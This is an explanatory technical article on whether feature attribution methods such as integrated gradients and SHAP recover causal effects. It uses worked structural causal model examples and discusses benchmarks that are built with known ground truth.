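# Do feature attributions recover causal structure? Evidence from structural causal models with known ground truth

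## What is a feature attribution, and what would make it causally correct?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input, or feature, a score for its part in that prediction. In an example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a model estimates the probability of flu from a patient's symptoms. Sneezing and headache receive positive scores, and the absence of fatigue receives a negative one. A doctor can compare these scores with medical knowledge before acting on the prediction.

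The scores in such a list do not show which way the influence runs, so a feature with a high score may not be a cause. Doctors would not conclude from a high score for sneezing that sneezing causes flu, because they already know that flu causes sneezing. Where nobody yet knows the causes, an analyst has no such knowledge to correct a mistaken reading. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine learning is now entering scientific fields of this sort, where researchers use the model only as a means of studying nature. One can test whether the scores identify causes, provided that both "attribution" and "cause" have exact definitions.

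### What the standard methods compute

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution relative to a baseline. Take a model f, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a second input x′, the baseline. The attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction f(x). The baseline represents absence, since blaming something for an outcome means comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. For an image classifier it might be an all-black picture. Many methods also have a property called completeness, which makes the vector a division of the prediction among the features:

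a₁ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

An obvious candidate for the scores is the gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes as one input changes. Gradients can vanish where a feature matters, though. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero. This f climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the prediction is a full point higher than at the baseline x′ = 0. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient over the whole straight line from baseline to input:

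IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole difference in f. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the integrals for all the features add up to the total change in f along the line. The attributions depend heavily on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the model f = x₁·x₂ and the input (1, 1) as an example. IG gives (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) but (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), because only the second feature changes in that case.

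DeepLIFT, presented in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, and needs only one backward pass through the neural network. If Δx and Δt are the differences from the reference at two connected neurons, the multiplier between them is the contribution of x to Δt, divided by Δx. In a weighted sum, each input contributes its weight times its own difference (the Linear rule). For a nonlinear unit with one input, the multiplier is Δt/Δx (the Rescale rule). Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do in the chain rule. The contributions add up to the output's difference from its reference, so DeepLIFT satisfies completeness. On the ReLU example, DeepLIFT also gives 1.

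Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the prediction when only the features in the set S are present. With d features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words: add the features one at a time in a random order, note how far the prediction moves when i arrives, and average over all orders. SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applies this to models, with the average prediction as the baseline.

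Most models cannot run with an input missing, so Shapley values depend on how the absent features are filled in. Conditional Shapley values draw the absent features from their distribution given the values of the present ones, so the value of a set S of present features is v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Marginal Shapley values draw the absent features from the data without regard to the present ones. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version and use the marginal version as an approximation, assuming the features are independent. Researchers still disagree about which version is right when the features are dependent. For a linear model with weights wᵢ, the marginal Shapley value of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]).

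LIME, the method behind the flu example, treats the model f as a black box. It generates variations of the input, runs f on each, and fits a simple model g to the results, usually a linear one with few terms. The fit minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the squared error between f and g, weighted by π towards variations close to the input, and Ω penalises complexity. The coefficients of g are the attribution. They describe f only near that input and may not satisfy completeness. Lundberg and Lee show that the same regression gives Shapley values with a different choice of weights.

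Permutation importance measures how much accuracy a model loses over a whole data set when the analyst shuffles one feature's values across the rows, which breaks the feature's link with everything else. The result applies only to that model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, 2018) stresses that a variable that is important to one accurate model may be unimportant to another.

Some tests also include plain measures of statistical dependence for comparison. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only when the two are independent. The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) also measures dependence, using kernels, which are functions that measure how alike two data points are. HSIC is large when points that are alike in one variable tend to be alike in the other. In *Reliable Explanations or Random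 Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) use both as "non-explanatory reference baselines". To score each feature at a single input, they add Gaussian noise around that input and estimate the dependence within the resulting set of points.

### Structural causal models and interventions

The causal side of the comparison needs a different kind of object. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, give the usual definition. A structural causal model (SCM) has one equation for each variable,

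xᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of xᵢ, εᵢ)

together with a distribution for the noise terms εᵢ, which are independent of one another and stand for everything the equations leave out. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph, in which no chain of arrows ever leads back to its start.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. In the SCM, it replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The result can differ sharply from what one would expect after observing X = x. Kaddour and colleagues use the example of an espresso machine with a pressure gauge on its boiler. A low reading is good evidence of low pressure, but breaking the gauge and forcing it to zero does not change the pressure.

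The total effect of X on an outcome Y is the change in Y that an intervention on X causes through all paths in the graph. The direct effect is the part that passes through no other measured variable, and we find it by changing X while holding those variables fixed.

### Graph A: one model, two answers

Consider the following SCM, graph A, in which all noise has mean zero:

- X1 is pure noise with variance 1.
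- X2 = 0.8·X1 + noise with variance 0.36.
- Y = 2·X2 + noise.

The causal graph is the chain X1 → X2 → Y. X1 and X2 both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. X2's variance is the sum of 0.64 from X1 and 0.36 from its own noise. Given enough data, a model trained to predict Y from both features learns f = 2·x2, because X1 adds no information about Y once X2 is known.

For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), IG gives (0, 2), because the gradient of f is (0, 2) everywhere and each feature moves by 1. In the SCM, however, raising X1 by one raises X2 by 0.8 and therefore Y by 1.6, while raising X2 by one raises Y by 2, so the total effects are (1.6, 2). In any linear SCM, a variable's total effect on Y can be found by multiplying the coefficients along each path from the variable to Y and adding the products.

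| Quantity in graph A | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| IG, DeepLIFT, marginal Shapley values, linear LIME without a penalty | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Permutation importance (rise in mean squared error) | 0 | 8 |
| Direct effect on Y of raising the variable by one | 0 | 2 |
| Total effect on Y of raising the variable by one | 1.6 | 2 |

Given only X1 = 1, the expected value of X2 is 0.8 and the expected prediction is 1.6. X1 therefore changes the expected prediction by 1.6 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added after X2, so its conditional Shapley value is the average, 0.8. X1 gets credit for the information it carries about X2, even though f ignores X1. Mutual information also gives X1 credit. With Gaussian noise, the mutual information between X1 and the model's output is −½·ln(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.51 nats. The local procedure of Sengupta and colleagues may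 give a different figure. If it perturbs the two inputs independently of each other, they are uncorrelated in the perturbed samples, and X1's score is zero.

The attribution (0, 2) correctly describes how far the model's output moves when one input entry changes and the other stays fixed. But if we change X1 itself and let X2 respond, the effect on Y is 1.6. X1 affects Y only through X2, so holding x2 fixed removes the entire effect of X1.

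Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, which is 2 here. The total effects of X1 and X2 sum to 3.6, because both include the influence that starts at X1 and passes through X2. A method that satisfies completeness therefore cannot return both total effects.

Flaxman and colleagues include the same chain among five small SCMs with which they contrast predictive and causal attribution. They train a gradient-boosted tree model and explain it with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models. The upstream variable gets a low score although intervening on it has a large effect on Y. Their own target, the feature intervention effect, is

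E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]

divided by the standard deviation of Y. Before that division it would be 3.2 for X1 and 4 for X2 in graph A, twice the total effects in the table, since the intervention spans two units.

### Correct about the model, or correct about the world

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use separate symbols to distinguish the true features of an object from the algorithm's inputs. The two normally have the same values, but one can change an input without changing the object. In this technical sense, the inputs cause the output whatever the causal relations in the world may be. An attribution is correct at the model level if it agrees with how changing the model's input affects its output, and correct at the world level if it agrees with how changing the real variable affects the real outcome. Checking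 correctness at the model level requires only the model and, for some methods, the distribution of its inputs, while checking it at the world level requires the SCM.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use ice cream and drownings to illustrate the gap between a model's behaviour and real-world causes. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales raises its prediction when someone enters a higher sales figure, so an attribution that gives sales a positive score describes the model correctly, even though banning ice cream would not prevent drownings. According to *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), it is easy to mistake such a description for a causal claim about the world because the usual explanations sound causal but normally describe only the model's structure.

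A feature's effect on a model's output is sometimes nearly the same as its effect in the world. When a bank lets a model decide on loans, for example, whatever changes the model's output also changes the decision. Even then, an applicant who takes a second job to raise the "income" entry may also change other entries on the form.

Cheng and colleagues also prove conditions under which a quantity computed from a model identifies direct causes in the world. Their model intervention effect is the change in the prediction when one feature goes from 0 to 1 and the other features stay fixed. Suppose that the data include every relevant variable, no feature is an effect of Y, the model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data exactly, and the independencies in the data are exactly those the causal graph implies. Then the average of this effect over the data is non-zero for the direct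 causes of Y and zero for every other feature. Graph A meets these conditions, so the average is non-zero for X2 and zero for X1. Because the result covers only direct causes, an analyst who takes a zero to mean "no influence" would wrongly discard X1, whose effect is four fifths that of X2.

The attribution also depends on which model is trained. If a data set generated from graph A had no column for X2, the best available predictor of Y would be f = 1.6·x1, and IG would give X1 a score of 1.6, its total effect. If the column were added and the model retrained, the score would drop to 0, even though X1's causal effect on Y had not changed.

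More than one attribution vector can be correct at the model level. For the model min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), IG gives the first feature all the credit, (1, 0), while Shapley values computed from the same baseline give (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues constructed this example and call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". In graph A the model is linear, and IG, DeepLIFT and marginal Shapley values all coincide, so they differ from (1.6, 2) entirely because of the difference between the model and the world.

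### Causal order and effect ranking

"Causal ordering" has two meanings in this literature. Cheng and colleagues use it for which variables come before which in the graph. They note that knowing this for every pair among m features takes about m²/2 facts, whereas their theorem needs only m, one for each pairing of a feature with the outcome. Sengupta and colleagues use it for a list of features sorted by the size of their effect, such as X1 ≫ X3 ≫ the rest. Better names are "causal order" for position in the graph and "effect ranking" for the sorted list.

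In graph A, X1 comes first in the causal order, but X2 has the larger effect, 2 against 1.6. IG's scores of (0, 2) rank X2 first, which matches the effect ranking. Anyone who took the highest score to mark the start of the causal chain would therefore get the chain backwards.

### Why the scoring needs a known SCM

With real data, the true effects are rarely available for comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an empirical test of attribution methods and gave up. One could alter the highest-scoring pixels of an image and see whether the classifier's confidence falls, but it may fall because the altered image resembles nothing in the training data. With every test they could think of, they couldn't tell whether a bad result came from the altered data, the model or the attribution method. They turned instead to axioms such as completeness, which constrain how a method treats the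 function f but don't show anything about the world that produced the data.

Collecting more data does not necessarily help. Kaddour and colleagues call a causal quantity identifiable if one can compute it from the distribution of the observed data. If it is not identifiable, no amount of observational data is enough to determine it. Flaxman and colleagues note that SCMs that generate identical data but imply different effects of interventions are common unless one restricts the kind of equations allowed. Experiments can supply the missing information, but experimenting on each of a model's features is seldom feasible, and for features such as age it is hard to say what the intervention would be.

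Researchers can avoid this difficulty by writing the SCM themselves. They generate a table of data from the equations, train a model on it, compute the attributions, and then work out the true effects by replacing one equation at a time. Flaxman and colleagues use eleven families of SCMs. For four of them, all with linear equations, a formula gives the exact effects. For the other seven, they simulate the effects by drawing many samples from the altered SCM for each value of the intervention and averaging Y. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes a version of IG that follows the causal graph. In its main benchmark, the method uses the SCM's true equations rather than estimates of them, so estimation error cannot explain a low score.

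Even when the SCM is known, an evaluator must still choose which quantity the attributions should recover. Total effects, direct effects and shares of a single prediction can all be computed from the same equations, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), for example, counts both direct and indirect influence, but it aims to divide up the difference between one prediction and the average, and it explicitly excludes estimating effects across a population.

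Whether an attribution counts as correct also depends on the metric. *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports the Spearman correlation between attributions and true effects, which compares their rankings and ignores their sizes. On graph A, IG would have a Spearman correlation of 1 with the total effects, even though it gives a score of 0 to a variable whose effect is 1.6.

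## Can an attribution reveal which variable causes which?

In graph A, IG gives X1 a score of 0, although X1's total effect on Y is 1.6. No attribution method that works only from the model and its data can reliably return 1.6, because a second SCM generates the same data but gives X1 no effect on Y.

### Graph B: the same data with one arrow reversed

Graph B differs from graph A in the arrow between the two features:

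- X2 is pure noise with variance 1.
- X1 = 0.8·X2 + noise with variance 0.36.
- Y = 2·X2 + noise, as before.

The causal graph is now the fork X1 ← X2 → Y. No directed path leads from X1 to Y, so raising X1 by one does not change Y, and the total effect of X1 is 0. The total effect of X2 is still 2.

Suppose all the noise is Gaussian and the noise in Y has variance 1 in both graphs. Since every mean is zero, the variances and covariances then determine the joint distribution. In both graphs, X1 and X2 have variance 1 and Y has variance 4 + 1 = 5. The covariance of X1 and X2 is 0.8, that of X2 and Y is 2, and that of X1 and Y is 2 · 0.8 = 1.6. The two joint distributions are therefore identical, so any dataset is equally likely under graph A and graph B.

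The best model is therefore also the same in both graphs, f = 2·x2. An attribution method takes a model, an input and perhaps a baseline or some background data, none of which differs between the graphs, so its scores must be the same in both. The correct total effects are (1.6, 2) in one graph and (0, 2) in the other, so any method that aims at total effects is wrong in at least one of them. This means the total effect of X1 is not identifiable from observational data, and both *Guide, Not Bind* (2026) and *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) point out that a larger sample would not help in cases of this kind.

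| At the input (1, 1) | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| IG and marginal Shapley values, graphs A and B | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional Shapley values, graphs A and B | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Direct effects, graphs A and B | 0 | 2 |
| Total effects, graph A | 1.6 | 2 |
| Total effects, graph B | 0 | 2 |

IG and marginal Shapley values match the direct effects in both graphs, and they happen to match the total effects in graph B. Conditional Shapley values don't match the total effects in either graph. Their score for X1 is 0.8, halfway between X1's total effects in the two graphs.

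The conditional scores do match a different causal quantity in graph A. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes filling in the absent features by intervention, so that the value of a set S is E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. In graph A, setting X1 to 1 raises the expected value of X2 to 0.8, just as observing X1 = 1 does, and the causal Shapley values are (0.8, 1.2). In graph B, setting X1 does not change X2, and the causal Shapley values are (0, 2). They therefore equal the conditional scores in graph A and the marginal scores in graph B, so an analyst who does not know the graph cannot tell which scores to use.

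Even the match with direct effects depends on the direction of the arrows, which the data do not determine. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026), a review of the field, uses a Gaussian chain of three variables as a running example and lists a third graph with the same distribution, in which both arrows point backwards. With the numbers used here, Y is pure noise with variance 5, X2 = 0.4·Y + noise with variance 0.2, and X1 = 0.8·X2 + noise with variance 0.36. The best predictor of Y is still 2·x2 and IG still gives (0, 2), but neither feature has any effect on Y. X2 is now a symptom of Y, like sneezing in the flu example. This is why the theorem of Cheng and colleagues, which identifies direct causes from a model's behaviour, requires that no feature is an effect of the outcome.

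The same ambiguity appeared when Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021) fitted causal graphs to real measurements of altitude and temperature in *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models*. Depending on the random seed, one of their programs, DAG-GNN, which assumes linear equations, produced a graph in which altitude affects temperature or one in which temperature affects altitude.

### What can orient the arrow

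An experiment can distinguish the three graphs if it intervenes on the right variable. If we raise X2 by one from outside, Y rises by 2 and X1 stays the same in graph A, Y rises by 2 and X1 by 0.8 in graph B, and X1 rises by 0.8 and Y stays the same in the reversed chain. Raising X1 instead changes X2 and Y in graph A but changes neither in graph B or the reversed chain, so we can't tell those two apart however often we repeat the experiment.

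Knowing the time order also helps. If X1 always happens before X2, then X2 cannot cause X1, which rules out graph B. Establishing an effect of 1.6 also requires an assumption about hidden causes, because a hidden variable H may cause both features. Suppose H has variance 1, and X1 and X2 each equal √0.8·H plus separate noise with variance 0.2. Each feature again has variance 1, and their covariance is again 0.8. If Y = 2·X2 + noise, the joint distribution is the same as before, but X1 has no effect on Y even though it comes first.

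Without experiments or time order, one can still make progress by assuming more about the equations. Ni explains the reasoning behind LiNGAM, a method for linear SCMs with non-Gaussian noise. Take graph A and write ε₂ for the noise in X2. If we regress X2 on X1, the residual is ε₂, which is independent of X1. If we regress X1 on X2, the residual is

X1 − 0.8·X2 = 0.36·X1 − 0.8·ε₂

and X2 itself is 0.8·X1 + ε₂, a different mixture of the same two ingredients. The residual and X2 are uncorrelated. But by a result called the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, they can be independent only if X1 and ε₂ are both Gaussian. With uniform noise, for example, X2 reaches its highest value only when X1 and ε₂ are both at their highest, so the residual can then take just one value, whereas in the middle of X2's range it varies widely. The residual is independent of the predictor only when we regress the effect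 on the cause, and this reveals the arrow. Noise that is nearly Gaussian leaves only a faint trace of the difference, which a small sample may not show.

The attribution does not reflect this evidence. With uniform noise, the best model is still f = 2·x2 in both graphs, so IG still gives (0, 2) in both, even though the data are now enough to tell the graphs apart. The information about direction is in the joint distribution of the features, and IG uses only the function f.

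Nonlinear equations can identify causal direction, as non-Gaussian noise can. If each variable is a nonlinear function of its causes plus independent noise (the additive-noise assumption), the residual test generally fails in the wrong direction even when the noise is Gaussian. One can also assume that all the noise terms have the same variance, in which case a variable without causes has the smallest variance. That rule doesn't help here, because X1 and X2 both have variance 1. Ni also warns that changing a variable's units changes its noise variance, which can violate the equal-variance assumption without changing the causal graph.

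### Attributions inside causal discovery

Causal discovery is the task of inferring the causal graph from data, and several recent methods use Shapley values or gradients for it. Shapley values carry information about which variables are neighbours in the graph. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) proves that, when the data's independencies are exactly those the graph implies, adding a feature increases the value of every possible set of other features if and only if the feature is a direct cause or a direct effect of the target. In graph A, X2 meets this condition and X1 does not, since X1 adds nothing once X2 is present. X2 also meets it in the reversed chain, where it is an effect rather than a cause. The theorem concerns the separate terms of the Shapley sum, and the sum itself can be nonzero for a feature that is not a neighbour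 of the target, as with X1, which has a conditional Shapley value of 0.8.

Renero, Maestre and Ochoa (2025), in *ReX*, build a discovery method on Shapley values. They train a neural network and a set of boosted trees to predict each variable from all the others, compute SHAP values on repeated subsamples, and link two variables if the pair is selected often enough from the SHAP values. To orient these initially undirected links, they regress each variable on the other and use HSIC to test whether the residual is independent of the predictor. This step relies on the additive-noise assumption and would fail on graph A with Gaussian noise, where the residuals pass the test in both directions.

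SHAP values do affect direction in one later step. Merging the graph from the neural network with the graph from the trees can produce a cycle or two opposing arrows. ReX then favours the arrow with the lower "SHAP discrepancy", which for an arrow from Xⱼ to Xᵢ is the squared difference between Xᵢ and the SHAP values of Xⱼ, divided by the variation in Xᵢ. In the running example, with marginal Shapley values, the best linear predictor of X1 is 0.8·x2, which gives X2 → X1 a discrepancy of 0.36. The best linear predictor of X2 is about 0.33·x1 + 0.30·y, which gives X1 → X2 a discrepancy of about 0.58, because Y accounts for part of the prediction. These numbers are the same in both graphs, so the rule favours X2 → X1 in both, which is the wrong direction in graph A.

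On 200 simulated data sets with 10 to 25 variables, ReX mostly had a median F1 score above 0.7, where F1 combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. Its results varied more on linear and polynomial equations. Trouble in the linear case would be expected with the Gaussian noise that Renero and colleagues assume, but the polynomial case must have some other explanation. On measurements of 11 signalling proteins, 95% of ReX's arrows were correct, and it found 47% of the true ones. However, some of the arrows' directions came from outside the data, because Renero and colleagues gave every method a list of which proteins belong upstream and which downstream, and this fixes the direction of any link between the two groups. With the same information and default settings, the PC algorithm, a standard method based on independence tests, got 46% of its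 arrows right. So SHAP values may well be good at selecting links, but Renero and colleagues say that one should not interpret such attributions as causal explanations.

A bolder claim comes from Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*. They train a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to forecast the next values of several time series, and recover the causal graph from the gradients of its forecasts. Their theorem says that variable j affects variable i after a delay of ℓ steps exactly when

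E[(∂ log p(Xᵢ,ₜ | past) / ∂xⱼ,ₜ₋ℓ)²] > 0

that is, when the predicted distribution of Xᵢ is sensitive to the value of Xⱼ ℓ steps earlier. The theorem requires that no hidden variable creates a false link, that every effect takes at least one time step, that the model's input reaches far enough back, and that no dependence cancels out by accident.

Attributions can distinguish the two graphs when the running example has delays, because the order of the measurements makes the two data distributions different. Let X2 at time t be 0.8 times X1 at time t − 1, plus noise. A good forecast of X2 then has a gradient of 0.8 with respect to the last value of X1, while a forecast of X1 has a gradient of zero with respect to the past of X2. If the arrow is reversed, the two gradients swap. Wang and colleagues note that any model that fits the conditional distribution would work, not only a transformer.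 Their gradients show only direct links. If Y responds to X2 one step later, a forecast of Y that already uses the last value of X2 has zero gradient with respect to X1, and one has to multiply the gradients along the path to get X1's effect on Y, which is 1.6.

If X1 affects X2 within a single time step, such as the same day in daily data, the original problem returns. Wang and colleagues treat such effects as a kind of hidden cause. Hidden causes can produce false links, so they pass the transformer's graph to a conventional discovery algorithm to resolve them. In their simulations, the transformer matched or beat the standard algorithms overall, but its accuracy fell as the number of hidden variables grew.

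*Transforming Causality* (2025) also derives a graph from a trained forecasting model. It estimates gradients by nudging each input up and down and recording the change in each forecast, then draws an arrow from an input to a forecast variable if the largest change over all delays exceeds a threshold. Users can rule out links in advance by masking parts of the network's attention. The method always draws arrows from inputs to forecasts, so the gradients determine only whether an arrow exists.

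A network can also learn causal direction from examples. *Deep Learning of Causal Structures in High Dimensions* (Lagemann, Lagemann and colleagues, 2022) trains a network on variable pairs whose causal relation is already known, then uses it to classify the remaining pairs, without attributions. Part of the network's input is a picture of the joint density of two variables. For X1 and X2 with Gaussian noise, swapping the two variables doesn't change this picture, so any information about direction would have to come from the known pairs and the surrounding graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates a graph before it computes attributions, but it uses the PC algorithm, which would leave both links in graph A without arrows.

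The causal discovery method SCORE works entirely from gradients, but they are gradients of the data's log-density, not of a predictive model. Ni describes how it finds the last variable in the causal order. With additive Gaussian noise, the second derivative of the log-density with respect to a variable that affects no others is constant across the data. If the equations are suitably nonlinear, this derivative varies for every other variable. In a linear Gaussian SCM it is constant for all variables, so SCORE cannot identify which one is last.

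### When the scores miss structure that the data do show

CXPlain, a 2019 explainer that its developers presented as causal, trains a second model to estimate how much a predictor's error grows without a given feature. Zečević and colleagues applied it to patients simulated from an SCM with four variables. Age affects food habits and health, food habits affect health, and only health affects mobility directly. For a 93-year-old patient with poor mobility, CXPlain scored age highest, food habits second and health lowest.

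The argument from graphs A and B does not explain the error in this ranking. Once health is known, age and food habits add nothing to a prediction of mobility, and one can check this from the data without knowing the arrows. A perfect predictor would use health alone, so its error would grow only if health were removed. The ranking may be wrong because the predictor relied on correlated features or because the second model's estimates were inaccurate. The example uses one small SCM and a few patients, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

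The scores also had no sign. This patient ate well, which should have improved his mobility, but the scores showed only that food habits mattered a great deal. For a similar patient, age and food habits swapped places in importance, and for another both became unimportant. Zečević and colleagues consider these changes inconsistent because the same equations generated every patient's data. This objection is weaker than the others, because the equations are nonlinear and a variable's effect can really differ from one patient to the next.

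## How do standard methods score when the true causes are known?

The error in CXPlain's ranking could come from either the predictor or the explainer. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) call this ambiguity the "blame problem" in *XAI-Units*. To resolve it, an evaluator needs a case where the right attribution is known in advance. Researchers have built such cases by designing the data, by designing both the data and the network, or by writing a full SCM, and a high score means something different in each.

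### Designed data and trained models

The easiest approach is to generate data in which the designer knows which features determine the label, train a model on them, and check whether the attributions pick out those features. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, count Zhou and colleagues (2022) among several groups that work this way. A simple example is a set of images of squares and circles, labeled by shape.

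XAI-Bench, a 2021 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, applies the idea to tables of numbers. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the data imitate common statistical distributions, and the correct attributions follow from the distribution. Some attributions, such as conditional Shapley values, depend on that distribution. In graph A, the exact conditional Shapley values at the input (1, 1) are (0.8, 1.2), so software that returned (0.6, 1.4) would be off by 0.2 on each feature. A perfect score on such a test shows that the software computes conditional Shapley values correctly, but not that those values describe causes, since graph B would give the same result.

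A different objection is that the trained model may not use the features the designer intended. For example, a network can recognise a square from its whole shape, its straight lines or just its corners. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An attribution method that gave the centre zero importance would describe this network correctly but score badly against the designer's list of relevant features.

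The statistician Leo Breiman used the term Rashomon effect for the fact that many models of the same kind can be equally accurate while relying on different information. Graph A shows a mild version. With noise of variance 1 in Y, the best model is f = 2·x2, which explains 80% of the variance in Y. The model f = 0.5·x1 + 1.6·x2 has a mean squared error only 0.09 higher and explains 78%. Training on a modest sample could produce either model. IG at (1, 1) gives (0, 2) for the first model and (0.5, 1.6) for the second, and both attributions describe their models exactly. The second attribution is further than the first from the direct effects, (0, 2), but closer to the total effects, (1.6, 2), even though its model is slightly less accurate.

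A designer can reduce the problem by ensuring that no other feature can replace the relevant one, so an accurate model has to use it. In the images of Zhang and colleagues, the objects at the edge were evidently enough to determine the label. Lee and colleagues have a similar reservation about OpenXAI, another benchmark, which generates clusters of normally distributed data. Its reference attributions are correct for the most accurate possible model, which ordinary training may not produce.

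### Networks built by hand

Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a neural network by hand instead of training it, so they know what it computes. The network receives an image with patches of several foreground colours on a background of another colour, and has to find which foreground colour covers the most pixels.

It detects colours with simple arithmetic on whole numbers. The building block is

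I₍>i₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

which is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting two of these blocks gives a unit that responds to one number only:

I_N(x) = ReLU(I₍>N−1₎(x) − I₍>N₎(x))

To detect 5, for instance, the unit subtracts "greater than 5" from "greater than 4". At x = 5 the result is 1 − 0 = 1, and at x = 6 it is 1 − 1 = 0. A pixel has three such numbers, for red, green and blue, and the detector for the colour (R, G, B) is

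C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

C is 3 − 2 = 1 if all three numbers match and 0 if only two match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour, and a softmax function turns the counts into probabilities. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, comparable to a small conventional image classifier.

Every foreground pixel affects the output, and pixels of the same colour affect it equally. A pixel of the target colour raises that colour's probability and should get a positive score, while a pixel of a competing colour lowers it and should get a negative score. Zhang and colleagues used these known effects to test DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks that builds on DeepLIFT. DeepSHAP highlighted the right pixels, but it gave some positive scores and others negative scores even when they were close together and had similar colours.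 Nothing in the network's arithmetic would justify the difference, so the error in this test comes from the attribution method.

To put numbers on such comparisons, Zhang and colleagues adapt precision and recall, two standard measures from classification. Let aⱼ be the attribution of feature j, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and let gⱼ be 1 if the feature is relevant and 0 if it is not. Then

precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ|

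recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|

Precision is the share of the total score that goes to relevant features, and recall falls when a relevant feature's score is too low. In graph A, IG's scores of (0, 2) become (0, 1) after scaling. If "relevant" means that the model uses the feature, only X2 is relevant, and precision and recall are both 1. If it means that the feature causes Y, both features are relevant. Precision is still 1 because the whole score goes to X2, which is a cause, but recall drops to ½ because X1 gets nothing.

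A hand-built network is better for exposing bad methods than for certifying good ones. Zhang and colleagues call a method faithful for a class of models if its score reaches some threshold on every model in the class. A method that falls short on one network in the class is therefore not faithful, but passing on one network is little evidence that it would pass on the others. For this reason, they present their networks as a sanity check, and they acknowledge that an evaluation based only on designed networks could be biased.

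Zhang and colleagues also used the design to examine the problem that had led Sundararajan and colleagues to give up on empirical tests, which is that altered images are unfamiliar to the model. They added channels that respond to any colour outside the designed set and connected them at random to the later layers, so that an unfamiliar colour produces unpredictable output. Because they knew the correct attribution in advance, they could see how this affects tests that alter the input, and they concluded that the usual tests of this kind are unreliable.

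### Small tests of single behaviours

Lee and colleagues also build networks by hand, but each one isolates a single kind of behaviour, as a unit test checks a single function. Their package has seven generators for tabular data, two for images and one for text, and each tabular generator comes with a matching network. The simplest network returns a weighted sum of its inputs. In another, the weight of a continuous feature depends on a category, just as the importance of salary for a credit score might depend on the client's age group. In a third, some features cancel others. Lee and colleagues compare this to a patient's normal temperature, which would usually suggest a lower risk of death but is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug.

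Some of these tests depend on choices about what the right answer is. In one test, the network's output depends on a feature being zero, as a heart disease model's output might depend on a heart rate of 0. Lee and colleagues think such a feature should get a non-zero score. With a baseline of zero, IG must give it a score of zero because the feature does not differ from its baseline. With a baseline of 70 beats per minute, IG could give the heart rate of 0 a large score. The failure depends on the baseline as well as on IG, so an analyst who chose the baseline to represent a healthy patient might never encounter it.

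Another network adds the same contribution from certain features to every class's score. These features do not affect the class probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A good attribution of a probability should therefore give them zero, but an attribution of one class's score before softmax should not. The evaluator has to specify which output the attribution explains before judging it.

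Lee and colleagues know every weight in their networks, but they offer no correct attribution for networks that compute arbitrary logical formulas or for a test of what they call shattered gradients. An example of a shattered gradient is ReLU(x − 100), whose gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 100 while the output hardly changes. In these cases, the package uses general measures instead, such as how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Knowing the mechanism completely does not always determine how to divide the credit, as the example of min(x₁, x₂) also showed.

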